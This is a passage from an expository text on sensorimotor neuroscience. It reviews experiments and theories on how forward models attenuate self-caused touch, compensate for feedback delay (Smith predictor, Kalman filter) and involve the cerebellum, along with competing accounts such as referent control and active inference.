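When two children trade blows, each will often insist that the other hit harder. *Two Eyes for an Eye* (Shergill, Bays and colleagues, 2003) reports a controlled version of this exchange, in which six pairs of adults took turns pressing on each other's left index finger. The researchers told each person to apply the same force they had just felt, and neither knew the other's instructions. A motor applied the first force, which was 0.25 newtons. On average, the force rose by 38 per cent at each turn, and after eight turns it had grown by 3.2 newtons.

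To find out why, the researchers tested 12 other people one at a time. A motor pressed on the left index finger, and the person matched the force either by pressing on that finger with the right hand or by moving a joystick that controlled the motor. People matched the force fairly accurately with the joystick but pressed too hard with the right hand. A straight line fitted to the right-hand matches was 49 per cent steeper than the line for the joystick and had an intercept 0.53 newtons higher. If joystick matching were perfect, people would have pressed with about 3.5 newtons of force from the right hand to match 2 newtons from the motor.

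People also caused the force themselves when they used the joystick, yet they felt it with little attenuation. Shergill and colleagues suggest that the brain's predictive mechanism does not operate in such an unusual arrangement. That is plausible, but it means that "self-caused" is too broad a description of what the brain attenuates.

Force matching also depends on memory, since people have to remember the target while they reproduce it. Valè, Tomić and colleagues (2025), in *Divisive attenuation based on noisy sensorimotor predictions accounts for excess variability*, separated attenuation from memory effects by comparing finger matches with joystick or slider matches to the same target. Memory should affect both equally, so the difference between them isolates the attenuation. In one data set of more than a hundred people, the finger force was on average 1.61 times the slider force, so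 self-applied force felt about 38 per cent weaker. The ratio was higher in older adults (1.97) than in young ones (1.45), and lower in people with schizophrenia (1.37) than in healthy people of similar age (1.71).

Valè and colleagues also tested whether the brain subtracts a fixed amount from self-applied force or divides it by a fixed factor. Division fitted the data much better in every healthy group. They take this as evidence that the brain predicts how strong the force will be. But the brain could divide every self-applied force by 1.61 without predicting its strength, using a gate that lets through a fixed share of any touch. Their finding that finger matches varied more from trial to trial than slider matches, even at equal average force, is better evidence for prediction, because an imperfect prediction would add its own noise.

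### When the expected contact does not happen

The brain could also identify a touch as self-caused after the event, without a forward model. If a person feels a tap on both fingers at the same moment, the brain might infer that one finger tapped the other and weaken the sensation in retrospect.

Bays, Flanagan and Wolpert (2006), in *Attenuation of Self-Generated Tactile Sensations Is Predictive, not Postdictive*, tested whether the attenuation depends on prediction or happens after the fact. Ten people tapped with the right index finger on a sensor fixed just above the left one, and a motor almost immediately tapped the left finger with a force of 2.7 newtons. This was much like tapping one finger with the other through a solid object. In one sixth of trials, the tap came half a second late, which gave a baseline without attenuation. In another sixth, the researchers secretly moved the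 sensor away, so the right finger met only air, but the motor still tapped the left finger when contact would have occurred.

The tap felt 0.71 times as strong as it really was with normal contact, 0.73 times with the sensor missing, and 0.95 times when it came late. Even without the expected contact, then, the tap felt about as weak as it did with normal contact. If the brain had worked backwards from what both fingers felt, it would have had no basis for treating the tap as self-caused when the sensor was missing.

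To check whether people had simply learned to connect the tap with a downward movement of the finger, the experiment included ten other people who made the same movement without ever touching the sensor. They showed no significant attenuation, even though the tap was just as predictable, coming at the same point in their movement almost every time. Unlike electric fish, which learn to cancel any pulse that regularly follows their command, these people didn't learn to cancel the tap. Bays and colleagues conclude that attenuation of human touch depends on predicting contact between the fingers. However, each person completed only 300 trials, which may have been too few for them to learn to cancel the tap.

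### Brain activity before self-touch

A prediction must form before the sensation it predicts, but most brain-imaging studies had measured the response to the touch itself or averaged activity before and after it. *Motor Prediction Reduces Beta-Band Power and Enhances Cerebellar–Somatosensory Connectivity before Self-Touch* (Job, Andersen and colleagues, 2026) instead used magnetoencephalography, which records the brain's magnetic fields with millisecond precision.

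Twenty-four people felt a brief tap, driven by a puff of air, on the left index finger. In the self-touch condition, they triggered it by pressing a lever directly above that finger with the right index finger. In the misaligned condition, they made the same movement with the lever 25 centimetres to the right. In the external condition, the tap came without any movement. The researchers also recorded activity in trials without a tap and subtracted it to remove the effects of movement and posture.

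Between 45 and 65 milliseconds after the tap, the touch cortex responded less to self-touch than to misaligned touch. From about 75 milliseconds, the response was weaker in both movement conditions than in the external condition. In a separate force-discrimination task, a self-made force of 2 newtons felt weaker than an external one by between 0.07 and 0.22 newtons (95 per cent confidence interval). This reduction of about 4 to 11 per cent is far smaller than the 38 per cent Valè and colleagues found with force matching, so the size of the effect depends greatly on the task.

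In the half-second or so before the tap, beta waves were weaker for self-touch than for misaligned touch. These rhythms of 13 to 30 cycles per second often weaken when people prepare to move or expect a touch. Activity in the left cerebellum also predicted later activity in the right touch cortex better for self-touch than for misaligned touch. The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, is where many researchers expect to find forward models. This difference in prediction disappeared when the researchers reversed the recordings in time, and they found no significant difference in the opposite direction, from touch cortex to cerebellum.

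This is the most direct evidence so far of a predictive signal before human self-touch, but it is a statistical relation between two recordings. Nobody blocked the cerebellum's output to see whether the attenuation stopped. The beta result was only just significant (p = 0.0245, with a threshold of 0.025). Job and colleagues acknowledge that a related measure, how closely the two areas' rhythms matched, may have differed partly because the match fell in the misaligned condition.

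### Why the world looks still

The eyes jump several times a second, and each jump moves the image across the retina, but people rarely notice. Vision is less sensitive during the jump, which helps to hide the blur this causes. The reduced sensitivity does not explain why objects seem to stay in place even though their images land on a different part of the retina afterwards.

Everyday observations suggest that the command to the eye muscles helps the brain judge whether the world has moved. If you close one eye and press gently on the side of the other through the lid, the room appears to move. The usual explanation is that the push moves the eye without the normal command, so the brain does not compensate for the movement. By contrast, the afterimage of a bright flash stays at one point on the retina, yet in a dark room it seems to travel wherever you look, as if the brain had compensated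 for a shift in the image that did not happen.

Jean-René Duhamel, Carol Colby and Michael Goldberg found a possible mechanism in 1992. In their recordings from the monkey parietal cortex, described earlier, neurons responded to a spot of light before the eye movement that would bring it into their receptive field. This anticipatory shift could let the brain check whether an object has stayed where it was by comparing views of the same place before and after the movement.

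Sommer and Wurtz's experiments blocking the relay in the thalamus show how much the monkey relies on this information. In their task, two spots flash and disappear, and the monkey has to look at where each one was, in order. For example, the first spot might be 10 degrees to the right of the starting point and the second 10 degrees above the first. The second spot is up and to the right of the starting point, but once the monkey has looked at the first, it needs to look straight up. A monkey that failed to allow for its first movement would look up and to the right, and land 10 degrees too far to the right.

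Sommer and Wurtz reported in 2002 that the second eye movement did go astray in this way when the relay was blocked, but the errors were much smaller than a complete loss of the signal would have caused. The brain therefore probably has other sources of the same information. Neurons in the frontal cortex still responded to spots in their usual receptive fields, so the weakening of the shift there, which Sommer and Wurtz reported in 2006, was not a general loss of response.

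Together these experiments show that a corollary discharge causes at least part of the shift and helps monkeys aim their eyes. They provide less direct evidence about why the world looks still, because the task measured where the monkeys looked, not whether the scene appeared to move.

### General suppression during movement

People are less sensitive to touch on a moving limb, even when something else moves it. *Mere Expectation to Move Causes Attenuation of Sensory Signals* (2008) reports that a touch felt weaker although it came before the cue that told people which finger to move. They could not have prepared the right movement, so the later movement must have masked the earlier touch. When people could guess which finger they would have to move, expecting to move it was enough to weaken the touch.

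This kind of suppression could explain weaker sensations in the hand that moves. It does not explain why Blakemore, Frith and Wolpert's participants felt less attenuation when the stroke on their resting palm was delayed, or why Bays and colleagues found no attenuation in people who moved without expecting contact. In the experiment by Job and colleagues, the movement was the same whether the lever was above the finger or 25 centimetres away.

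Data analysed by Valè and colleagues count against any suppression that depends on the effort of pressing, including suppression that spreads from the active hand to the resting one. Such suppression could have explained why a joystick, which takes less force, produces little attenuation. The data came from an experiment in which a motor halved, preserved or doubled the force that one finger applied to the other. To produce the same force on the resting finger, people had to press four times as hard when the motor halved the force as when it doubled it, yet the estimated attenuation factor hardly changed across the three conditions (1.18, 1.20 and 1.19).

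A less specific process may also contribute to the weakening of self-caused touch. In *Vision Fine‐Tunes Predictions of Bimanual Self‐Touch*, Cemeljic and Kilteni (2026) applied forces to the resting left hand of 28 people while the right hand was reaching towards it. The forces felt weaker even when they came before the hands met, though the reach had not caused them. This attenuation grew as the hand approached when people could see, but was more even throughout the reach when they were blindfolded. It made no difference whether the hand was heading for the finger that received the force or for another finger.

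Cemeljic and Kilteni argue that vision helps the forward model predict when contact will occur. This fits the gradual increase, but an exact prediction of the touch should not have made a force feel weaker when it came early or on the wrong finger. The brain seems to weaken the sensation of touch over a fairly broad period and area around the expected contact, which is closer to a timed gate than to the fish's detailed negative image.

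### Prediction from any cue

People usually know when a stimulus will come if they cause it, but may not if a machine delivers it. Perhaps the brain weakens any sensation it can predict, and a motor command is just one useful cue. This would explain why a delayed touch feels stronger, at least until people have learned the delay. It could also explain why the later part of the brain response was reduced in both movement conditions in the study by Job and colleagues.

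It explains the early part of that response less well, because people could predict the timing of the tap equally well with the lever in either position. It also doesn't explain why the ten people who never made contact showed no attenuation of a perfectly regular tap. Valè and colleagues conclude that a touch has to be predictable for the brain to attenuate it, but that predictability is not enough.

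Some researchers argue that prediction makes a touch feel stronger. In 2022, Thomas and colleagues reported that people felt a touch more intensely when their own action led them to expect it. Job and Kilteni (2023), in *Action does not enhance but attenuates predicted touch*, replied with three experiments that added a baseline of external touch, which the earlier work had lacked, and found that predicted touch felt weaker than this baseline. They also argue that the touch in one of Thomas and colleagues' experiments was more like an external one, because the active hand never made contact and the relation between movement and touch kept changing.

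The case for general prediction is stronger in vision. *The effects of action-based predictions in early visual cortex* (van Kemenade and Muckli, 2026) describes a brain-imaging experiment in which a tone indicated which way a striped pattern would tilt. Eight seconds later, the pattern appeared either when people pressed a button or automatically after a fixed interval, so they could predict it in both cases. Early visual cortex responded more strongly to the patterns people triggered, the reverse of attenuation. People judged small differences in tilt equally well in both conditions.

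Van Kemenade and Muckli do not claim to have refuted the forward model. Their patterns lasted 500 milliseconds each and appeared in pairs, so the scanner may have missed a brief suppression at the start, and people may have paid more attention when they had to press the button. The result still shows that causing a stimulus does not always weaken the response to it.

### Pre-activation of sensory areas

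Another possibility is that an action raises activity in the sensory cortex in advance, as if the expected stimulus had already begun. The real stimulus then stands out less against the higher background and seems weaker, although nothing has suppressed it.

Pre-activation could explain why a tap felt weak in Bays and colleagues' experiment even when the fingers failed to meet, because the preparation would already have happened. If pre-activation were specific to a time and place, it could also explain the effects of delay and misalignment. Job and colleagues' recordings do not exclude it, because a change in the touch cortex should precede the touch under both accounts. Force matching is harder to explain. If people judge a force by how far activity rises above the background, a fixed increase in the background should reduce every perceived force by the same amount, but Valè and colleagues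 found that the reduction grew with the force. To produce that pattern, the pre-activation would have to grow with the expected force.

Van Kemenade and Muckli looked for pre-activation directly. Before the pattern appeared, a computer could identify its tilt from activity in early visual cortex in 54.5 per cent of trials when people were going to press the button and in 56.2 per cent when they were not (guessing would give 50). The two figures did not differ significantly. Expecting a pattern therefore produced some advance activity specific to it, but acting added nothing the scanner could detect. Recordings of the brain's electrical activity have shown stronger pre-activation a few hundred milliseconds before an action, an effect that a scanner could easily miss.

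The dispute over pre-activation is mainly about how the brain uses a prediction. If the activity that precedes a sensation depends on the motor command and resembles the sensation, the brain still needs something like a forward model to produce it.

### Regression to the mean

Johnen and Zimmermann (2025), in *Regression to the mean explains perception of action consequences*, propose a more radical alternative, that people judge a predictable sound partly by the average loudness of the sounds they are used to. Suppose the average is 60 decibels and the judgement moves a tenth of the way towards it. A tone of 80 decibels would then seem like 78, and a tone of 40 like 42. Experiments with loud tones would therefore show attenuation, and experiments with quiet tones would show the opposite. Both findings do occur in studies of self-made sounds.

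Johnen and Zimmermann tested 330 people in three experiments. In the first, people compared the loudness of two tones. One group triggered the first tone with a key, while the other heard it at an unpredictable time. Both groups overestimated quiet tones and underestimated loud ones, but this bias towards the average was about twice as strong for the self-triggered tones. In the second experiment, people did not cause the tones, but could tell from two moving bars or a flash when to expect one. The bias was about as strong as it had been with the key, with moderate statistical evidence that there was no difference. In the third, people triggered the tones, and either most were loud or most were quiet. A rare quiet tone among loud ones seemed about 4 decibels louder than it was.

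For tones that follow a key press, this explanation works better than a forward model that can only suppress. The same bias towards the average also appears in force matching. People using a slider tend to overshoot weak forces and undershoot strong ones, which Valè and colleagues attribute to memory. But people who press directly on the finger overshoot at every force level, whereas the bias should make them press too softly when the target is strong. The bias should also be the same for both methods, so it cannot explain why finger and slider matches to the same target differ. Nor does it explain the experiment with the missing sensor, in which the test tap always had the same strength but attenuation depended on whether people expected contact.

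Johnen and Zimmermann caution that hearing and touch may differ. A key press has no natural connection with a tone, and their participants did not know beforehand how the tone would sound, whereas people have touched their own bodies all their lives. People have also heard their own voices all their lives, and Whitford and Ford report that the weaker response to one's own voice depends on hearing it undistorted.

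## How forward models help to control movement

A forward model can also help an animal to control its own body. Sensory feedback is delayed, so it shows what a limb was doing a moment ago, but a controller has to correct the limb's current movement. If a hand moves at 20 centimetres per second and visual feedback is 100 milliseconds late, the hand is already 2 centimetres beyond where it appears to be.

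Delays of this size are normal. According to *Neural Evidence of the Cerebellum as a State Predictor* (2019), signals from the muscles take about 50 milliseconds to reach the cortex, and signals from the retina take about 100 milliseconds to reach the higher visual areas. Acting on the signals takes longer. In *Disruption of State Estimation in the Human Lateral Cerebellum*, Miall, Christensen and colleagues (2007) cite estimates of 100 to 300 milliseconds for using vision to correct a movement in progress.

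While feedback is delayed, a forward model can estimate where the hand is now. It takes the hand's last reported position and adds the effect of every command sent since then. This is an example of state estimation, which means working out the present position and motion of the body or the world from predictions and imperfect measurements. If the estimate indicates that the hand is about to pass its target, the brain can slow the hand down before feedback about the overshoot arrives.

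### Why late feedback causes overshooting

Suppose a hand rests 8 centimetres to the left of a target. Every tenth of a second, a simple controller moves the hand by the full error it measures, but its measurement is a tenth of a second old. The first move puts the hand on the target. The controller still measures the hand at its starting point, so it moves the hand another 8 centimetres to the right. A tenth of a second later, it measures the hand on the target and does nothing. It detects the overshoot a tenth of a second after that and starts to move the hand back. The delay causes another overshoot on the way back, so the hand swings between 8 centimetres left and 8 centimetres right of the target forever.

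One remedy is to correct more gently. If the controller moves the hand by only half the error it measures, the hand takes twice as long to reach the target and overshoots by 2 centimetres before settling. A forward model lets the controller be both quick and steady. After the first move, the controller still measures an error of 8 centimetres, but it subtracts the 8-centimetre move it has just commanded and sends no further command.

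The Smith predictor, which engineers developed for processes with long delays, arranges this calculation in two loops. The inner loop runs the forward model and gives the controller an immediate estimate. The outer loop delays a copy of that estimate for as long as the real feedback takes to arrive, then compares the two. If they match, they cancel, and the controller can behave as if there were no delay. If the hand moved only 6.4 centimetres on a command of 8, the comparison shows a shortfall of 1.6 centimetres, which the controller makes up with its next move. *A computational scheme for internal models not requiring precise system parameters* (2019) describes how Miall and colleagues applied the design to human movement and placed the forward model in the cerebellum.

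### Weighing the prediction against the senses

*Embodied sensorimotor control* (2025), a review of computer models of movement, describes difficulties other than delay. Noise affects both the commands and the senses, and the senses may provide only part of the information the controller needs. A forward model running by itself will drift because its small errors accumulate, whereas errors from sensory noise do not.

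The Kalman filter, which engineers also use in navigation and robotics, combines the two sources according to how reliable each one is. Suppose a hand is moving to the right in the dark. The last estimate put it 10 centimetres from its starting point, with a variance of 0.5. (Variance is the average squared error, here in square centimetres, so a larger variance means more uncertainty.) The latest command should carry the hand 2 centimetres further, so the forward model predicts 12 centimetres. Muscles never carry out a command exactly, and this adds another 0.5 to the variance, which makes it 1. The position sense in the arm then reports 13 centimetres, with a variance of 4. The filter calculates

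gain = 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.2

new estimate = 12 + 0.2 × (13 − 12) = 12.2 cm

new variance = (1 − 0.2) × 1 = 0.8

The gain is the share of the prediction error that the filter accepts as a correction. If the brain simply averaged the two figures, it would get 12.5 centimetres with a variance of 1.25, which is worse than ignoring the position sense altogether. As long as the two errors are unrelated, no other weighting gives a smaller variance than 0.8. In the notation used earlier, where x' is the predicted state and y' the predicted input,

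new estimate = x' + K(y − y')

where y is the actual input and K is the gain. The term in brackets is the prediction error. In the electric fish, this error marks events in the outside world and also trains the model. Here it corrects the estimate of where the body is.

The gain changes during a movement. If the hand starts in full view, its position is certain, and the first update in the dark has a gain of 0.5 / 4.5, or 0.11. As uncertainty grows, the filter relies more on the senses. With these figures, the gain levels off at about 0.3, when each correction removes as much uncertainty as the next movement adds.

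### Judging the position of an unseen hand

Wolpert, Ghahramani and Jordan (1995), in *An Internal Model for Sensorimotor Integration*, looked for signs of this process in people. Eight men gripped a handle that could slide left or right. A light showed them their arm for two seconds and then went out. They then moved the handle slowly until they heard a tone, which came after 0 to 30 centimetres of movement, and used a trackball to put a cursor where they thought their thumb was. On some trials, motors applied a force of 3 newtons to the hand, either assisting or resisting its movement.

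The men overestimated how far they had moved. The average error grew to 0.9 centimetres over the first second and then slowly shrank. The variance of their judgements also rose for about a second, then levelled off at around 2 square centimetres. The assisting force increased the overestimate and the resisting force reduced it, but neither affected the variance.

A Kalman filter reproduced all of these results when the researchers made its forward model overestimate the effect of force on the arm. This pushes the estimate too far ahead, and the error grows until the increasing weight given to the senses limits it. An estimate based on commands alone would have become steadily worse. Wolpert and colleagues argue that an estimate based on the senses alone could not explain why the two forces had opposite effects on the error.

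The match is less impressive than it sounds. The researchers built the exaggeration into the model because people overestimate, and they chose three other settings by trial and error, although they report that the general shape of the curves depended little on these choices. They also gave the forward model the motors' push as an input, whereas an efference copy would carry information only about the person's own command. *The role of differential delays in integrating transient visual and proprioceptive information* (2014) points out that people do not overestimate in every experiment of this kind. *A nonlinear updating algorithm captures suboptimal inference* (2018) warns that simpler methods can often produce the same behaviour as an ideal statistical estimate, so behaviour that fits the ideal does not show how the brain produced it.

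Wolpert and colleagues made falsifiable predictions. Errors and variance should keep growing in people who have lost the position sense in their arms. People without a working forward model, perhaps because of damage to the cerebellum, should underestimate how far the hand has moved.

### Reaching after stimulation of the cerebellum

Miall and colleagues disturbed the cerebellum directly with transcranial magnetic stimulation, in which a coil held against the head produces brief magnetic pulses that disrupt the neurons beneath it. Participants, wearing goggles that blocked their view, moved their right hand slowly to the right. At an unpredictable moment, they heard a sound that was their signal to reach quickly for a remembered target up and to the left. On half the trials, the coil delivered three pulses to the right side of the cerebellum in the 150 milliseconds after the sound, while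 the person was preparing to reach.

To aim at the target, the brain has to know where the moving hand is. If cerebellar stimulation made the brain rely on old information while the hand moved right, it would plan the reach from a point too far left and start it at the wrong angle. In 32 people, the reach after stimulation began 5.1 degrees clockwise of its usual direction. That direction would have been correct from a point 4 centimetres to the left, where the hand had been 138 milliseconds earlier. When 13 people moved to the left instead, the reach began 2.8 degrees anticlockwise of its usual direction, which corresponds to information 134 milliseconds old. When nine people held the hand still before reaching, so that old information about its position was still accurate, the direction did not differ significantly from that in the control conditions.

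The reversal and the result with the stationary hand rule out several other explanations. If the pulses had disrupted an inverse model, the reach should have been impaired whether or not the hand was moving beforehand. If they had made people forget where the target was, the error should not have depended on the direction of the earlier movement. The pulses were loud and startling, and people began to reach about 90 milliseconds early, when the hand had not gone as far. This early start does not explain the error, because a startling noise without cerebellar stimulation led to equally early reaches that began in the normal direction. Miall and colleagues acknowledge that the pulses might have affected the cerebellum less when the arm was still, though they think this unlikely.

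The experiment provides good evidence that the cerebellum helps to keep the estimate of the hand's position up to date, but weaker evidence that it does so with a forward model. The hand had been moving steadily before the sound, so the brain could have multiplied the hand's sensed speed by the delay and added the result to its sensed position. For a hand moving at 20 centimetres per second with a delay of 100 milliseconds, this gives the missing 2 centimetres without a motor command. This method fails only when the command has just changed, because the sensed speed is then out of date as well. An experiment that stimulated the cerebellum just after people stopped or reversed the hand would distinguish this method from a forward model.

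### Movement and speech after damage to the cerebellum

Damage to the cerebellum causes ataxia, a loss of coordination in which reaching movements veer off course or oscillate. Losing a forward model and having to rely on delayed feedback might well have the same effect. In *Cerebellar patients have intact feedback control* (2020), a model without a Smith predictor described patients' reaching, while a model with one fitted the reaching of healthy people of similar age.

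In *Feedback and feedforward control are differentially delayed in cerebellar ataxia*, Cao, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025) obtained a different result when they asked 17 patients and 18 healthy people to follow a wandering target in virtual reality. The cursor showing the hand's position also jittered. Because the target and the jitter varied independently, the researchers could separate the planned response to the target from the correction of errors. The same equations described both groups, although the researchers had expected the damage to distort the planned response. The patients differed only in timing. Their planned response lagged by 245 milliseconds, against 185 in the healthy group, and their corrections by 144, against 123.

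The patients also corrected errors more gently, with a gain of 1.0 instead of 1.3. Simulated patients tracked slightly worse when the researchers gave them the healthy gain. The patients may therefore have adapted to a longer delay by making smaller corrections, which also steadied the simple controller above. This possibility makes it hard to infer from patients what the healthy cerebellum does. *Disentangling acute motor deficits and adaptive responses* (2025) makes the same point about chronic damage, where the original fault is hard to separate from the ways patients compensate for it. Cao and colleagues also designed their analysis mainly to test for an inverse model, so it provides only indirect evidence about forward models.

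Speech allows a more direct comparison of explanations. When equipment alters the sound of people's vowels as they speak, they shift their voices to compensate, and people with cerebellar degeneration often shift them more than healthy people do. In the preprint *Modeling framework disentangles cerebellar mechanisms in speech feedback control*, Pongos, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested five functions that researchers have attributed to the cerebellum, including forward modelling and movement timing, in one simulation of the vocal tract. They simulated about a million utterances to find which settings best reproduced each group's voices.

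The groups differed far more in the noise of the forward model than in anything else. When the researchers gave the simulated patients the healthy value for this noise, the mismatch with the patients' real voices grew about fivefold. Doing the same with the timing setting nearly doubled the mismatch, and the other settings mattered little. The Kalman filter may explain the effect of this noise. In the worked example, raising the variance of the prediction from 1 to 4 raises the gain from 0.2 to 0.5, so the speaker responds more strongly to what they hear.

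However, changes in the timing setting could partly offset changes in the noise, so different combinations of the two could produce similar speech. The simulation also included a state estimator built around a forward model, so the comparison can identify which part of such a system best accounts for the patients' speech, but it cannot establish that the brain works this way.

### Signals between the cerebellum and the cortex

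If the cerebellum makes predictions from motor commands, information should flow to it from the cortex before a movement and back to the cortex once the movement has begun. Romano, van Driessche and colleagues (2025), in *Stage-dependent cerebrocerebellar communication during sensorimotor processing*, found this order in mice moving their whiskers. Activity in the motor cortex led activity in the cerebellum by about 2.4 milliseconds in the 200 milliseconds before a movement, and lagged behind it by about 2.5 milliseconds in the 200 milliseconds after the movement began. Activity in the cerebellum also resembled that in the touch cortex more than that in the motor cortex, as expected if the cerebellum is predicting sensations.

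But the cerebellum also receives touch signals from the whiskers, so the resemblance might reflect real sensations rather than predicted ones. As with the crayfish's eye, the decisive test would be to keep the motor command but prevent the movement. *Temporal dynamics between the whisker sensorimotor cortex and the olivocerebellar module* (2026) measured the timing of signals in the same circuit and presents its forward-model scheme as hypothetical.

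*Corticocerebellar Effective Connectivity During Adapting to vs. Ignoring Delayed Visual Movement Feedback* (Wang and Limanowski, 2026) reanalysed brain scans of 20 volunteers who opened and closed one hand in time with a pulsating dot. The volunteers could not see their hand, but a virtual hand copied its movements 100 to 600 milliseconds late. When they had to keep the virtual hand in time with the dot, and so allow for the delay, the right cerebellum had a stronger influence on visual areas that respond to motion. When they had to ignore the virtual hand, this influence was absent. Wang and Limanowski interpret the influence as a prediction of what the hand will look like. They inferred it from the timing and pattern of blood flow, and their models explained about 24 per cent of the variation in the data, so the result is only suggestive.

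*Neural Evidence of the Cerebellum as a State Predictor* reports that the cerebellum's present output predicts its future input, which is a more specific sign of a forward model. But a smooth movement changes little from one moment to the next, so any signal that follows it closely will also predict the next input to some extent.

Other findings count against treating the whole cerebellum as a forward model. *Ground-truth encoding of self-motion in the primate cerebellar nodulus and uvula* (2026) describes neurons that responded similarly whether an animal moved its own head or something else moved it. Their activity did not change when the animal tried to move its head and could not. These neurons seem to receive no useful copy of the command, unlike the neurons deeper in the cerebellum that Brooks and Cullen recorded. *World Statistics Drive Learning of Cerebellar Internal Models in Adaptive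 Feedback Control* (2020) simulated a reflex that steadies the eyes and let an artificial cerebellum learn to improve it. The artificial cerebellum learned to act less like a forward model of the eye than like a lag compensator, a standard engineering filter that strengthens the response to slow changes relative to fast ones. The simulation was simplified, but it shows that a circuit can learn to improve movement without learning to predict it.

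### The charge that internal models cannot be tested

*The illusion of internal models in biological movement* (Mangalam, 2025) rejects the whole approach. Mangalam argues that researchers use "internal model" sometimes as a metaphor, sometimes as a mathematical tool and sometimes as a literal claim about neurons, and that they switch between these meanings when evidence goes against them. He also argues that a sufficiently flexible model can be fitted to almost any behaviour after the fact. In his view, neural activity that varies with movement is no better as evidence, because it is expected under any theory in a brain with so many connections. He adds that decades of work have failed to locate a circuit that demonstrably performs the calculation, and that a prediction would be useless without something in the brain to interpret it, which would itself need an interpreter.

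Mangalam proposes that movement emerges from continuous interaction between the nervous system, the body and its surroundings, rather than from internal models. In his account, a person reaching for a cup shapes their hand in response to what they see during the reach, without simulating the movement in advance. Many specialists disagree. *Purkinje Cells in Crus I and II Encode the Visual Stimulus* (2026) describes the evidence for a forward model in the cerebellum as strong.

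The argument about an interpreter is the least convincing part of his case. Synapses in the electric fish's hunting pathway cancel the effect of the fish's own pulse by physical subtraction, which works without anything having to read the prediction.

The claim that internal models cannot be tested is also too strong. Mangalam asks for interventions that impair behaviour in the specific way the theory predicts, and the experiment by Miall and colleagues comes close. If the error had stayed the same when the hand moved the other way, or persisted when the hand was still, that would have counted against their explanation. In a similar test, neurons in the nodulus and uvula did not behave as predicted, which narrowed the claim about the cerebellum.

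His complaint about flexibility is stronger. Cao and colleagues expected ataxia to alter the structure of the planned response, found that it did not, and concluded that the internal model was largely intact but late. That may be correct, but it also shows how the general idea can survive when a specific prediction fails. The successful fits of Kalman filters to behaviour are open to the same objection, because the researchers adjusted the filters to match the behaviour.

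If Mangalam's criticisms of the evidence are right but his broader philosophical argument is wrong, forward models are still well supported where experimenters have isolated the command and watched a prediction form, as in the electric fish. For human reaching, the evidence supports the view that people compensate for delay somehow, and a forward model is one possible explanation. Mangalam allows that internal models may be useful approximations in narrow cases, such as the cerebellum's role in controlling the eyes.

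### Moving a limb by shifting its point of balance

The physiologist Anatol Feldman has argued since the 1960s that the brain does not need to work out muscle forces. A muscle resists being stretched, partly because it is elastic and partly because spinal reflexes make it contract when it exceeds a threshold length. In Feldman's theory, the brain moves a limb by changing that threshold, and the muscles then pull the limb towards a new point of balance. Researchers call this equilibrium-point control or, in its later form, referent control.

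The hand can be roughly pictured as attached by a spring to a movable point, the referent position. If the spring has a stiffness of 1 newton per centimetre and the brain moves the referent position to 20 centimetres, an unloaded hand will settle at 20 centimetres, and a hand pushed back with a force of 3 newtons will settle at 17. The brain does not calculate a force in either case. The theory also explains why the reflexes that hold a posture do not resist a deliberate movement. Once the referent position shifts, the same reflexes pull the limb towards the new posture, much as von Holst's fish returned to whatever unusual posture they had adopted.

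Feldman also rejects the idea that efference copies tell the brain where a limb is. A muscle's activity depends on reflexes and loads as well as on the brain, so a copy of the signals to the muscles would not indicate the limb's position. He proposes that the brain combines the referent position with the sensed deviation from it. In the example, subtracting the deviation of 3 centimetres from the referent position of 20 centimetres gives the true position, 17 centimetres.

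This is mainly a challenge to inverse models, because elastic muscles and reflexes do much of what an inverse model would otherwise have to do. Muscle elasticity also reduces the need for forward models, because it acts immediately, without a nerve signal, and so helps to steady the limb before feedback arrives.

The theory is less successful at removing the need to estimate where the hand is. In its simplest version, the brain could set the referent position at the target and the hand would go there from any starting point. The initial direction of a reach should then not depend on where the brain estimates the hand to be, but in the experiment by Miall and colleagues it apparently did. A supporter of Feldman could reply that the referent position moves gradually from the hand to the target, so an error about the hand's position would affect the path. That reply is reasonable, but it means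 the brain again needs an up-to-date estimate of where the hand is.

Referent control and forward models are also compatible in principle. In the equation x' = f(x, u), u could be a shift in referent position rather than a force or a pattern of muscle activity. A brain that controls its limbs through such shifts could still learn to predict their effects and use the predictions before feedback arrives. Feldman's theory would change the forward model's input and might reduce the model's role.

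### Predictions instead of commands

In *Predictions not commands*, Rick Adams, Stewart Shipp and Karl Friston (2013) argue that the signals from the brain to the spinal cord are not motor commands. Their proposal belongs to active inference, a theory in which perception and action both minimise the same quantity (*Neurocomputational Mechanisms of Sense of Agency*, 2025). In simple cases, that quantity amounts to prediction error. The brain can reduce this error by changing its prediction to match the senses, or by moving the body so that the senses match the prediction.

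Suppose an elbow is bent at 90 degrees and the person wants it at 60. According to Adams, Shipp and Friston, the brain predicts the sensations of an elbow at 60 degrees and sends this prediction down to the spinal cord. There it differs from the signals arriving from the muscles, and reflexes contract the muscles until the signals match the prediction. In their account, the brain has no command to copy because it sends a prediction instead.

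The senses correctly report that the arm is still at 90 degrees. If the brain accepted this report, it would drop the prediction and the arm would never move. According to the theory, the brain avoids this by briefly giving less weight to sensations from the arm. Supporters of the theory connect this with sensory attenuation. In the Kalman filter, raising the variance of the sensory report from 4 to 99 would have this effect, because the gain would drop from 0.2 to 0.01.

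The electric fish is hard to reconcile with the general claim that brains send predictions instead of commands. Its electric organ discharges when a command arrives, and the fish learns to predict the results of that command. The organ does not stretch, so no stretch reflex could turn a predicted sensation into a discharge. The two theories are much harder to tell apart in human limbs, because a signal that makes the elbow bend could be either a command or a prediction that the reflexes fulfil.

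Some researchers see little conflict between forward models and active inference. *Preventing visual feedback of the moving limb during grasping* (2026) treats state estimation as complementary to predictive coding, the theory of perception on which active inference builds. According to the paper, state estimation specifies how the brain combines its prior expectations and motor commands with feedback, while predictive coding specifies how prediction errors update the result. *Brain Dynamics Underlying Reaching Movements Under Uncertainty* (2026) studies reaching within the framework of active inference, but still describes the cerebellum as using forward models to predict the results of actions.

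Active inference would leave most of the forward model in place. The brain would still have to predict how a bending elbow will look and feel, and would still correct its estimate with prediction errors. But the model would no longer take a separate motor command as input. The system's output would instead be the prediction it sends down to the spinal cord. To test whether the brain's expectations depend on that output, an experimenter would have to vary the prediction while the arm stayed in the same position.

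## How planning with a forward model differs

In planning, a controller runs a forward model on commands it might send and chooses among them by comparing the predicted results. When the motorised camera uses its model to detect the cat or to allow for a late image, the model instead receives the commands that the motor carries out.

### Planning as a procedure

The simplest planner proposes several actions, predicts the result of each, scores the results and picks the action with the best score. Suppose the camera has to centre a window that is 20 degrees to its right. The planner proposes turns of −10, 0, 10 and 20 degrees, with right as positive. The forward model predicts that the window will appear 30, 20, 10 or 0 degrees from the centre of the image, so the planner picks the 20-degree turn. An inverse model would have returned this command directly, whereas the planner finds it by trial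 and error inside the forward model.

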